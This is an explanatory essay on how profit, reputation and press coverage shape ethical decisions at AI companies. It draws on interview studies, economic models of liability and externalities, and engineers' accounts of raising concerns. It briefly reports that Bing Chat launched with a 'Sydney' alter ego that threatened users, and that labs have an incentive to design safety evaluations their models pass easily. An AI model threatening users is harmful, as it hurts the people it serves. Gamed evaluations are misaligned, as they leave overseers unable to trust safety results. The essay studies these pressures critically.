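# How reputation, press coverage and profit shape ethical decisions in AI companies

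## What are the incentives, and when are they misaligned?

People who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems are often the first to notice that a product could hurt someone. An ethical concern is a worker's judgement that a system, feature, contract or business practice may wrong or harm someone. Workers can seldom act on these concerns alone, because managers control schedules and budgets. Those managers also answer for the company's income and public image. Since about 2018, researchers have studied, mostly by interviewing people inside technology firms, how these pressures affect which concerns get attention, time and money.

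Three weeks before launch, a developer might find that its finished model makes far more errors for one group of users than for the rest. A proper fix would require new training data or new labels on the old data, and either would delay the launch. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them ethics workers, meaning employees whose job is to find and reduce harms from the company's AI products. They described similar situations, in which product teams often consulted them only after training a model, so any correction had to be rushed before the deadline, if it was feasible at all. "Sam", who had left a large technology company, recalled getting answers like "we have to get to launch". The teams had no time left in the schedule management had set, though nobody was hostile to her suggestions.

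### Who decides

In most of these firms, product managers allocate time, and they also gather the staff and money for a product. Ali and colleagues interviewed ethics workers who met resistance from product managers when a recommendation threatened the launch date. Large firms judge teams by a few headline numbers, such as revenue or monthly users, and employees' careers depend on improving those numbers and shipping on schedule. The quarter's figures reflect a delay but not any harm the delay prevented.

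According to Ali and colleagues, executives chose launch dates to beat investors' expectations. A former engineer told them that sometimes no vice-president would support an ethics team that was delaying someone else's product. An executive who sides with the developer comes into conflict with a colleague and may have a weaker quarter, while the benefit is hard to measure.

Company lawyers are accountable for lawsuits and fines, so they have the most reason to support fixing a flawed model when a law clearly requires it. They also have reason to worry about how colleagues record the problem, because a company that is sued must hand over internal documents to the other side during legal discovery. One participant in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (Wang, Datta and Dickerson, 2024) said that even a weak lawsuit could expose embarrassing material this way.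 A lawyer can therefore want the model repaired and still prefer that nobody describe the fault in an email. Communications staff are accountable for how the company looks. They rarely control a launch, but they can tell executives what the headlines might be if the company ships a flawed product or admits the flaw.

The board of directors can dismiss the chief executive, so it formally has the final say. But directors depend on executives to tell them about problems, and in an ordinary company they owe their duty chiefly to shareholders. Some frontier labs (companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) have changed that duty. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors are legally required to balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit.

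A developer who finds a fault in a model can report it, argue for a delay and appeal to senior staff, but usually cannot stop the launch. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of AI governance on this difference between being able to warn and being able to stop. The paper points out that before a rocket launch, a "no-go" from any station holds the countdown, and whoever gives it does not have to win an argument first. It asks every lab to name the person who can stop a model's launch in this way and the person who is accountable for approving it.

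### Profit, reputation and press coverage

Reputation, press coverage and profit drive most of what people at AI companies are paid to care about. Profit here includes revenue, growth and the ability to raise capital. Capital matters more in AI than in most software because labs commit to buying computing power years before they earn the money to pay for it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing for its initial public offering, Mowshowitz (2026) put the total Anthropic had raised at $141 billion and its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. A company in that position has to keep investors convinced that its next model will arrive and sell.

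Reputation is the company's standing with customers, recruits, investors and governments. Reputational risk is the chance of losing their business, labour, money or goodwill because of how the company's conduct looks. Participants in a study by Wang and colleagues suggested that finance and healthcare firms care more than most about how customers see their AI. One participant, an employee of a large bank, said that a bank loses people's trust when it damages its brand.

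These audiences do not all want the same thing. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, and could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. The same refusal may well have raised the company's standing with other people, including some it wants to hire. Executives trying to protect the company's reputation can therefore reach opposite decisions, depending on whose opinion they have in mind.

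Hidden conduct becomes public and affects a company's reputation mainly through press coverage. A person misjudged by an automated system sees only one decision, and can't tell from it whether the system treats other people better. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared many such decisions and reported that an algorithm used in US criminal courts mislabelled Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants. Until somebody publishes a finding like that, the conduct does little or no harm to the company's reputation. A manager who thinks only about reputation will therefore weigh how likely a harm is to become public and how bad it will look, rather than how much damage it does.

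### What "misaligned" means

A misaligned incentive is a reward or penalty that gives a company or employee a selfish reason to do something other than what would best prevent harm. Calling an incentive misaligned doesn't imply anything about anyone's motives, and incentives can be badly misaligned in one case and not at all in another. Suppose a product manager is deciding whether to delay the launch of a model that fails for some users. If those users are large customers who would notice within a week and cancel, she has a selfish reason to delay. She has much less of one if they are job applicants whom a customer's software will quietly reject, although the harm may be worse.

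Economists call the applicants' loss an externality, a loss that falls on people outside a transaction rather than on the company that causes it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies the idea to AI in general. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many of the harms from AI fall on third parties, such as people depicted in sexual images without their consent. Competition weakens the incentive further, since a developer that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to a less careful rival.

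None of this requires anyone to act in bad faith. Rosenbacke and colleagues, writing about the frontier labs, say theirs is "not a story about greed". Each lab controls only its own pace, so all of them may move faster than any thinks wise. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, similarly argues that review bodies at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft can stay in place but lose their influence as deadlines shorten, without anybody deciding to abandon ethics. Frimpong worked only from public documents, which are better evidence that the bodies exist than of how much they influenced a given decision, so the argument is best taken as a plausible mechanism.

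The same drivers can also favour caution. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) expect that a reputation for safety helps a lab to attract talent and customers, and that safer models lower the chance of a large incident that would ruin that reputation. Some safety work also improves the product. Researchers first developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots more helpful. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about making better use of human feedback. None dealt specifically with the risks that arise when AI systems interact with one another, and Delaney and colleagues saw little commercial reason for the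 labs to do more work on that topic. This is roughly what one would expect if incentives steer safety research, although a count of papers cannot rule out other explanations, such as some problems being more ready to be worked on than others.

Competition can also work in favour of safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a supply chain in which one firm provides a language model and several rivals build products on it. Competition generally leads the rivals to invest more in safety than would maximise the whole industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because it does not capture all the value its safety spending creates. These are game-theoretic results, without estimates of how large either effect is in practice. But a frontier lab that sells other firms access to its model is in the provider's position, which is some reason to look for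 underinvestment at the labs in particular.

### From the "techlash" to the generative AI race

Technology firms began to give ethics its own department after a series of scandals in the late 2010s. Green (2021) recounts several in the introduction to *Technology Ethics in Action*. False stories spread widely on social media during the 2016 US election. In 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a voter-profiling firm, had harvested data from millions of Facebook users without their permission to target advertisements for Donald Trump's campaign. The same year, journalists revealed Project Maven, in which Google was helping the US Department of Defense analyse drone footage. The public anger became known as the "techlash".

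Companies responded with statements of principles. One analysis that Green cites covers 36 prominent statements of AI principles, of which 2 date from 2014 and 16 from 2018. Microsoft, Google and IBM published their own, and ethics teams or advisory boards appeared at Microsoft, Google, Facebook and DeepMind, among others. The industry calls the work that followed responsible AI (RAI), which covers fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and related matters in AI products. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) describes the new ethics and governance staff as a "nascent class" of professionals and notes that they met with suspicion. Critics used the term ethics washing for statements or programmes about ethics that serve to improve an image or avoid regulation without changing conduct. Ali and colleagues prefer decoupling, an older term from the sociology of organisations for a gap between an organisation's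 stated policy and its daily practice, or between its practice and the results. Decoupling is easier to establish because it does not require an intent to deceive.

Responsible AI work in companies has become more professional, but its resources have not kept up. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners, the latest from August 2025. In the early studies, fairness testing was improvised, often by one motivated person or after a public embarrassment. Studies from 2023 onwards more often describe dedicated roles and regular procedures. However, more than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies rank this work below other AI development.

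After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, large technology firms and many start-ups rushed to release generative AI, systems that produce text, images or code. More people now saw why responsible AI mattered. But one of the 16 people Wang and colleagues interviewed in the summer of 2023 thought this had not made its advocates more influential, because the excitement had "mostly pushed the innovation impulse" and the business side had gained more momentum than they had. The race also drew attention to the frontier labs. Delaney and colleagues observe that reducing large-scale AI risks was an important motive for all three leading labs when they began, and warn that such companies may become more profit-driven as the stakes grow. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry must improve its most advanced models more slowly, and OpenAI's chief executive,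 Sam Altman, agreed.

### What the evidence can bear

Most of what outsiders know about decisions inside these companies comes from interviews. These are the best source for how a decision felt to the people involved, but they are easily skewed. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals to get their 25 interviews. Many declined because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or because company lawyers had advised against it. Wang and colleagues found their participants through personal networks, social media and referrals. Nobody knows whether interviews make companies look better or worse than they are overall, because people with a grievance may be readier to talk, while those who know of the most serious cases may be bound by contract not to.

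Managers' accounts should also be read with care. Ali and colleagues spoke to one director, outside the ethics teams, who said he had never noticed a fairness problem near a launch and that such problems rarely surfaced at a well-managed company. But academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

Of the 161 studies in the review by Deng and colleagues, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average. Only 9 included anyone from Asia. Only 2 ran controlled experiments, so the literature is much better at describing pressures than at measuring their effect. Some of the researchers have also worked for AI companies. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and one of Ali's three co-authors worked at Google. This gives them knowledge outsiders lack, but also a reason to be tactful. Surveys reach more people, about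 200 on average in the 28 studies that used them, but they mostly record what respondents believe or what policies their firm has, so a firm could score well despite severe decoupling between its policies and its practices.

Company filings carry legal weight because investors can sue over a misleading one. Vien (2025), in *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI*, reported that the share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk in their annual filings rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. The Conference Board, the business research group that did the count, called reputational risk the most immediate and visible threat from adopting AI. Lawyers write these risk sections to protect the company, so they list almost all conceivable dangers to shareholders and seldom rank them. Anthropic spent about 94 of roughly 300 pages on risk in its October 2026 filing. Chakravorti (2026),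 in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the company said little about the risks to people other than investors.

Leaked documents and court records show what staff wrote when they did not expect outsiders to read it, so they are the strongest evidence of what a company knew. But leakers choose what to copy, and each side's lawyers choose what to show the judge. Both sources also cover only disputes that went badly enough to produce a leak or a lawsuit.

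Former employees can speak more freely, unless they have signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company that is often made in exchange for money or shares. Those who left in protest are not a representative sample of their colleagues, so their claims are more credible when someone who stayed says something similar. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing there and kept his job, put the risk of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He also said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means making AI that is far more capable than people act as intended.

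Quiet successes are the hardest thing to find, because the press covers resignations and lawsuits but not a launch delayed by a month while someone repaired the training data. Companies sometimes prefer not to publicize such work. One of Wang and colleagues' participants worked at a social media company that kept silent about its responsible AI work for fear that any public claim would invite criticism.

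## When does protecting profit and reputation also prevent harm?

A company that cares only about its own income will still prevent some harms, because causing them would cost it money. It will not prevent others, including some much worse ones. A simple model with five quantities helps distinguish the two groups.

Suppose a developer finds a fault before launch and could remove it completely with a fix that costs C. Let p be the chance that the fault does harm if nobody fixes it, and v the chance that the harm then becomes public and people trace it to the company. Let L be what the company would lose in that case, in sales, fines, staff and political goodwill. Let H be the harm to other people, measured in dollars so that it can be compared with C and L.

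If the company does nothing, its expected loss is p × v × L, so a purely self-interested company makes the fix when C is less than p × v × L. If only harm to others counts, the fix is worth making when C is less than p × H. Both conditions include p, so the difference between them depends on how v × L compares with H. When the two are equal, the company makes exactly the fixes that are worth making. It makes too few when v × L is smaller than H, and too many when v × L is larger.

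The table gives invented figures for two cases. The first could be a chatbot that insults people in ways they are likely to screenshot and share. The second could be a screening tool that marks down some qualified job applicants for years.

| Invented figures | Embarrassing but mild output | Slow, diffuse harm |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the fix (C) | $2m | $2m |
| Chance of harm (p) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that it becomes public and traceable (v) | 0.9 | 0.05 |
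| Company's loss if so (L) | $10m | $20m |
| Harm to others (H) | $1m | $50m |
| Company's expected loss (p × v × L) | $4.5m | $0.5m |
| Expected harm to others (p × H) | $0.5m | $25m |
| Does a self-interested company fix it? | Yes | No |

The company spends $2m to stop the insults, four times their expected harm. It doesn't fix the screening tool, because the fix would cost four times what the company expects to lose, even though it would spare other people $25m. The difference between the harm (H) and the company's expected loss (v × L) is an externality, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a typical market failure.

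The incentives that Delaney and colleagues attribute to the leading labs roughly fit this pattern. Microsoft's reputation suffered when Bing Chat launched with an alter ego, "Sydney", that threatened users, so companies have a clear reason to make chatbots behave predictably. Delaney and colleagues expect research on power-seeking AI systems to improve a lab's reputation less, since most of that danger lies in the future. They also think most customers will hardly notice progress in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, although it may impress researchers a lab wants to hire. These are their judgements; they did not measure how much each kind of work improves a lab's reputation.

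The model also leaves out conscience, and even a little can change the decision. Suppose the company's managers count each dollar of harm to others as a six-cent loss to the company. The $25m of expected harm then adds $1.5m to the company's $0.5m expected loss, which is just enough to cover the $2m fix. Managers who care slightly more than that will repair the screening tool, but only if somebody has told them that the harm is close to $50m.

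### What competition changes

Suppose the fix also delays the launch, and the delay costs the company another $3m, mostly in sales lost to a rival. Stopping the insults then costs $5m in all. That is more than the $4.5m the company expects to lose if it does nothing, so it ships the chatbot as it is.

Other people lose little in this case, because the insults were mild. But the company would make the same choice if the output did $6m of harm. The expected harm would then be $3m, more than the $2m cost of the repair. Most of the extra $3m cost of the delay is a loss to the company but not to society as a whole, because the rival earns the sales that the company loses. Because of this competition, managers would also have to give other people's losses more weight before they repaired the screening tool. With the delay included, they would have to count each dollar of those losses as 18 cents,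 rather than six.

If every company delayed by the same amount, much of this extra cost would disappear. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that developers share large losses if they are all irresponsible, and that people sometimes overestimate how much developers' interests conflict. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence on how well these work in the long term.

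Competition can also raise L, since unhappy customers can go to a rival. In the invented case, the company would go back to fixing the insults, even with the delay, if the rival's presence raised its possible loss from $10m to a little over $11m. Something similar happens in Tsoy's model, which uses the example of travel agencies with chatbots. An agency's reputation suffers if its chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Each agency's profit rises when its rivals' costs go up, and this effect is stronger when their products are more alike. An agency that has fewer accidents can therefore win business from the others, so it has an extra reason to spend on safety.

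Tsoy models accidents that damage a firm's reputation or bring penalties, and he sets catastrophic risks aside. In his main model, the company that supplies the language model suffers no direct reputational loss and gains from safety only through the fees it can charge. His result is therefore reassuring mainly about harms that already cost somebody in the industry money. For the screening tool, where v is only 0.05, L would have to rise from $20m to more than $80m before the company paid for the repair, even without any delay.

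### Why a company may prefer not to know

Often someone at the company only suspects a fault and asks for time to study it. A written study makes the harm easier to trace, because it can leak or come out in legal discovery. It also makes the company look worse, because it shows that managers knew about the fault.

Suppose that a study of the screening tool raises v from 0.05 to 0.10 and L from $20m to $60m. The company's expected loss is then $3m, so it pays $2m for the fix, which leaves other people $25m better off on average. Without the study, the company's expected loss would have been only $0.5m. It is therefore at least $1.5m better off without the study, and it also saves the cost of doing it.

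This calculation slightly understates the study's value, because the study might have shown that there was nothing to fix. Suppose instead that a study could establish for certain whether the harm would occur. Half the time, the company would learn that the product was fine and pay nothing. The other half, it would pay $2m for the fix, because leaving a confirmed fault alone would carry an expected loss of $6m. On average it would pay $1m, which is still twice its expected loss without the study.

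In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, the economists Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model firms that can pay to find out how dangerous their products are. They compare a law that makes firms publish what they find with one that lets them keep quiet. Firms investigate less under mandatory disclosure because they cannot hide a bad result. Under voluntary disclosure, customers grow wary of a firm that keeps quiet, but they can't tell whether it is hiding something or never looked. Either law can be better for society, depending on whether the extra research under voluntary disclosure does more good than the hidden results do harm.

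However, in the part of the model where firms are not liable for harm, information is always worth something to a firm, even if it must publish what it learns, because a firm that knows the risk can set a better price. It may decline to investigate because the research costs too much, but it would never turn down a free study. In the invented case, the company with the screening tool would turn one down, because knowing about a harm increases the penalty for causing it.

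In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) asked almost 500 people eligible for jury service to consider cases in which a company's product had caused harm. They were more likely to award punitive damages, which are meant to punish, if the company had weighed the costs and benefits of making the product safer, even when the analysis was sound. Companies that placed a higher value on safety in their calculations also faced larger awards, apparently because participants used that value as a starting point for the award.

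Viscusi also describes two real cases. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after passengers were severely burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. It did so partly because the company had analysed the risk of such fires and the cost of design changes. Another jury awarded $250 million against Chrysler after a six-year-old was thrown from a minivan when its rear door opened in a crash. Changing the door latch would have cost $100,000 for tooling and 50 cents a vehicle, but Chrysler considered the risk insignificant. The family's lawyers said its officials had calculated that a fix would cost more, "in terms of bad publicity and lost sales", than hiding the defect and fighting the lawsuits. In effect, they accused Chrysler of comparing C with p × v × L.

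In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun found Viscusi's result unsurprising after the controversy over the Ford Pinto. Ford had rejected an $11 safety change to the car on the basis of a cost-benefit analysis. Many people think a company that knowingly sells a dangerous product behaves worse than one that doesn't know of the danger. That seems right, but it still gives companies a reason to stay ignorant. It is hard to say how strong that reason is, because Viscusi tested mock jurors on car accidents and judges often reduce large punitive awards. Viscusi also told Multinational Monitor (1999), a magazine critical of large corporations, that he had received money from Exxon in 1998 for research on punitive damages. It is unclear whether any of that money paid for this experiment.

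A company that wants to seem careful can also investigate risks only superficially. Delaney and colleagues warn that AI companies have an incentive to design safety evaluations that their models will easily pass, since a failed evaluation could damage their reputation. Paying outsiders to design the tests only partly solves this, because companies may prefer to hire the more lenient ones. Governments can require particular tests, but companies may do only those. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of American bicycle makers, who had to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

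### What managers measure

The model treats the company as one person, but a product manager decides whether to fix the insulting chatbot, while the company bears the $4.5m expected loss from it. If her bosses judge her on meeting the launch date, she may release the chatbot without the fix, even though fixing it would save the company money.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why such rewards go wrong. Their best-known example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. A bonus makes people work harder, but it also changes how they divide their attention between tasks. When tasks compete for time, paying for the one that is easy to measure draws effort away from harder-to-measure work.

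In one version of their model, a homeowner hires a builder. She can measure whether he finishes on time but not whether he pays attention to detail, and without attention to detail the job is worth nothing to her. Even a small bonus for finishing on time would lead him to put all his effort into speed, so she does best to pay a fixed price with no bonus. This assumes the builder will do a certain amount of good work without extra pay, which is plausible for many people who worry about the ethics of their products.

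Rewarding one task can also encourage another, if doing the first makes the second easier. This may be why training on human feedback, which makes chatbots both more helpful and less offensive, has received so much attention. By contrast, checking a finished model for errors that affect a small group of users usually just takes time away from the launch.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that employers should put easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, with strong bonuses only for the first. A salaried ethics team working alongside product managers with launch targets looks similar. But this arrangement only helps if the two jobs are really separate, and the ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed depended on the product teams' time.

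### Does ethics pay in the long run?

Defenders of the market make a good argument that ethical conduct is profitable for companies that plan ahead. A company sells its products for years, so if it hurts people to save $2m today, it may lose far more in future sales. On this view, executives who ignore ethical concerns are being short-sighted.

The classic version of the argument is Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), which explains when a firm will deliver the quality it promised even if no court can force it to and its managers place no value on honesty. In their model, the firm must earn more on each sale than it needs to stay in business, and must lose this extra income if it cheats. It will keep its promise as long as the future extra income is worth more today than the one-time gain from cheating. Suppose a good reputation earns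 a firm an extra $1m every year. That income is worth $20m today at an interest rate of 5% but only $4m at 25%, so at the higher rate the firm would cheat for a much smaller gain.

Rivals give customers somewhere else to go, but very strong price competition can undermine honesty by making each customer less valuable to the firm. If rivals force prices down until the firm earns no extra profit, it has nothing to lose when its customers leave.

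The argument fits some AI companies well. Wang and colleagues interviewed someone at a small firm in the hiring business whose customers included small companies that could not risk using biased systems. The participant said that without the trust of those companies and of underserved communities, "we will not make profits, we won't get customers". The frontier labs also have a lot to lose, since investors value them mostly for profits they have yet to make.

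But the argument holds only under several conditions. One is that people can see the harm. Klein and Leffler assume that customers tell each other about bad products at no cost, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all of them. Rejected job applicants, by contrast, may never learn that software was involved in the decision.

People must also be able to trace the harm to the company that caused it. Klein and Leffler note that if buyers cannot tell which firm made a bad product, the whole industry loses sales. If ten AI companies of equal size shared the blame for one company's mistake, that company would bear only a tenth of the loss. It would therefore have much less incentive to be careful, even though the other nine would have good reason to want it to be.

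Protecting profit and reputation prevents harm only when customers can leave and want to. In Klein and Leffler's model, the person who gets the bad product is also the one who stops buying it. But an employer may be quite happy with an AI screening tool, and the applicants it rejects have no contract to cancel. The AI company's concern for its reputation protects those applicants only if the employer cares about them or fears the reaction of someone who does.

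The company must also expect to last. If everyone knows when a firm will close, it has no reason to behave well in its final period. Customers who foresee this will not trust it in the period before that either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Klein and Leffler show that reputation can still work if the end date is uncertain, as it usually is. But a start-up that will run out of money in six months unless its launch succeeds has little reason to worry about its reputation in ten years. The same is true of a manager who expects to change jobs before anyone notices the harm.

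### Harms larger than the company

Reputation protects least against the worst harms, because the company's loss (L) cannot exceed what the company is worth, while the harm (H) has no such limit. This is true even though everybody would notice a catastrophe, so v may be close to 1.

Shavell (1986) argues in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage can lose only $30,000, so that person will take no more care than if the damage were $30,000. He applies the same reasoning to an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't and then spend too little on safety. In his model, a company that must pay for any harm it causes takes more care the more it owns, and takes none if it owns little enough.

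Suppose, again with invented figures, that an AI company is worth $100 billion and its next model has a one in a thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm to others is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $100 million, even if everyone is certain to trace the disaster to it. If it considered only its own losses, it would refuse to pay $200 million for a fix that removed the risk, even though the fix would be worth fifty times that much.

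The limit matters less if the company can avoid liability by being careful. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell shows that this rule can lead even a company that could not pay for the whole harm to take proper care, because it then owes nothing. The rule works best when courts know what proper care is, which is harder to determine for a new kind of AI system than for a car door.

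Market pressure also does less to prevent irreversible harm. Customers who leave after a bad product protect themselves next time, and other companies see what happened and become more careful, but neither helps much if the first accident does damage that nobody can repair.

A large enough disaster could also kill an AI company's executive, which gives her a reason for caution that the model leaves out. That is a strong motive, but it reflects only the risk to her own life, and the disaster would kill many other people. Her motive also depends on what she thinks her rivals will do. If she expects another company to release an equally dangerous AI model anyway, fixing her own does much less to lower her chance of dying but costs her company just as much.

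## Which ethical concerns can developers raise, and which go nowhere?

Managers can only weigh harms they have been told about, so it matters what happens when a developer speaks up. Interviews with engineers and ethics workers show a fairly consistent pattern. A developer who reports that a product doesn't work as the company intended can often get it fixed. It is harder to object to something the company does intend, and a developer who objects to the whole business can do little except refuse the work or leave. Many people get their way by presenting an ethical concern as something else.

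### From a bug to the whole business

For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they had to work on. They left "ethical" undefined because studies that start from a fixed principle such as fairness can miss other kinds of objection. They collected 115 survey responses between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. The survey respondents had been coding for 17 years on average, and 68 lived in North America.

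The researchers found these engineers mainly through Twitter, programming message boards and the blog of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. People with a bad experience had more reason to reply, so the study cannot show how common any concern is. It also reveals little about the largest technology companies, because only one interviewee worked for one at the time and he did not talk about concerns there. Most interviewees were contractors, worked for firms that sell to other businesses, or wrote software for companies outside the technology industry. Most were building "smart" systems of some kind, but the study was not limited to AI.

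Military use was the most common worry, mentioned by 17 people, followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). But Widder and colleagues found that a concern's outcome depended on how much of the employer's business it called into question. They distinguish four scopes of concern, from narrowest to broadest: a bug, a specific feature, a whole product and the organisation's reason to exist.

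Bugs can be easy to raise because nobody wants them. One interviewee noticed an error in simulations of construction cranes. Several crane accidents had been in the news, and his colleagues were "super on edge" about getting the simulations right. When he reported the error, they investigated and traced it to a data entry mistake. He did not have to persuade anyone that it mattered, because he and his managers wanted the same thing. Bugs do not always get this much attention, though. Another interviewee, a consultant, said his firm's cost-cutting left him struggling to do a good enough job.

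A feature is harder to challenge because somebody asked for it. On another job, the engineer who had reported the crane error had to write software that rounded down the GPS coordinates of properties when checking whether they qualified for insurance. He had lost belongings in a flood himself, and he realised the rounding would wrongly deny some people flood cover. He suggested the software answer "maybe" for properties on the boundary, so that somebody could check them. The client cut him off and told him she didn't care. His manager reprimanded him for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him if he didn't do the work, and he quit.

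A manager's agreement may not be enough either. Another engineer's boss wanted an app to show where workers were at all times, although most of them had installed it on their personal phones. The engineer proposed turning off tracking whenever a phone left the work site. His boss agreed that the company should not monitor people's comings and goings, but refused to approve the change because it was too much work.

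When a developer's concern is about a whole product, there may be no technical fix to propose. A data scientist at a marketing consultancy had to build a model to find people likely to take on unsustainable debt, so that a client could sell them high-interest loans. Improving the model would have made the problem worse.

The broadest concerns are about why the organisation exists. One interviewee worked on fraud prevention for a payday lender, which makes short-term loans at very high interest rates. The work itself seemed unobjectionable, but the business model did not. Objecting to the business model would have meant asking the founders to close the company, so it was "not really a concern you can raise".

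The model in the previous section helps explain why concerns get harder to resolve along this scale. Fixing a bug takes some of an engineer's time. Changing a feature may also upset the client, and dropping a product means losing all the income from it. For the payday lender, the cost of acting on the concern (C) was the entire company. A company's expected loss from ignoring a concern does not necessarily rise with C, especially when the people harmed are not its customers. The decision also passes to people further from the developer, since a team leader can usually approve a bug fix but only founders or directors can abandon a line of business.

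The crane and flood insurance cases differed in scope, but the crane error was also more likely to embarrass somebody. A bad crane simulation might have contributed to another accident in the news, whereas a family that failed to get flood cover would probably never have learned about the rounding. Both stories come from one engineer's memory, and he may not have known everything his managers were considering.

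Some engineers stopped work that they could not fix by argument. One told his manager to write him up or fire him, because he would not put hospital patients at risk by rushing out a software update. Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary. The engineer who had objected to tracking workers resigned, and later heard that the client had cancelled the project. The data scientist working on the debt model also left, and doubted that anyone still there had the skill to put it into use. But when another respondent turned down a contract, the company hired someone else. A threat to leave seems to work best when the person would be hard to replace.

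Respondents also said that savings, low debts and having no family to support had made it easier to act on their concerns. One interviewee could leave his job partly because of a life insurance payment after his father's death. Another pointed out that Indian engineers in the United States on H-1B visas may have to find a new employer quickly or leave the country if their job ends. The person who first notices a harm may therefore be unable to risk objecting. Some respondents found it harder to object because their boss was friendly. One interviewee thought remote work had helped him, since he felt more distant from his manager and cared less about the manager's opinion.

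### Why agreement does not lead to action

Large technology companies employ ethics workers to take up concerns like these. Ali and colleagues found that most product teams welcomed ethics workers and said they wanted to help, but their 25 interviews are mostly about why this goodwill so often had no effect.

The first barrier was pressure to launch quickly. Companies rewarded speed, and some wrote it into their official values, such as "move fast" at Meta and "bias for action" at Amazon. Ethics workers had more success when a team consulted them while it was still deciding what to build. Early advice matters especially when the best solution is not to use AI for a feature at all, as several participants said it had been in their own work. A team that has already trained its model will find this advice much harder to accept.

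Metrics were another obstacle. Many companies have a "North Star" metric, a number that every team is supposed to improve. "Dave", who worked in trust and safety, was advised early in his career to get the chief executive to adopt one for ethics, because that would change everything. Some product teams assumed that making a model fairer would make it less accurate or hurt revenue. Dave often heard this fear but did not find that models got worse in practice. Engineers who were willing to test for fairness wanted a target, and asked one participant whether it should be 80% or 85%. Often there was no legal standard or agreed answer.

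"James", a PhD student, interned at a large company that made its money from engagement, meaning the time and attention people gave its platform. His team studied whether the company should slow some activity down to prevent harm. To persuade anyone, they needed concrete evidence linking the platform to bad events in real life and showing that the company would lose more money by doing nothing than by slowing things down. James saw no evidence that strong while he was there, and the company's data systems made it hard to produce.

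In terms of the earlier model, the interns and ethics workers on James's team had to show that the cost of acting (C) was less than the company's expected loss (p × v × L). The harm to other people (H) is not part of that comparison, so the team could have proved enormous harm and still lost the argument. The team also bore the burden of proof, since the company kept trying to increase engagement when there was no strong evidence either way.

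The third barrier was frequent reorganisation. Companies rearranged their teams in the hope of working faster, much as they tested small changes to their products. James had three bosses during a three-month internship and could not draw on the knowledge of people who had been there longer, which would have helped him avoid repeating projects that others had tried. Reorganisations are a particular problem for ethics workers because most lack the authority to order a change. They depend on knowing which engineer will listen and which manager has influence, and they may have to learn this again after a reorganisation.

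All three barriers can produce decoupling, which Ali and colleagues divide into two forms. In the first, a company announces a policy that its staff do not follow. A school principal may likewise introduce a new teaching method but rarely visit classrooms to see whether teachers use it. In the second, staff follow the policy but it does little to achieve its purpose. A product team might complete every fairness review and still release much the same product as it would have without them. The researchers expect the second form to be common in AI ethics, because the results are hard to measure and much of the pressure for change comes from outside the company.

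They also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology firms about their companies' ethics teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team. Six replies from personal contacts are far too few to generalise from, but product managers are the people an ethics team most needs to reach.

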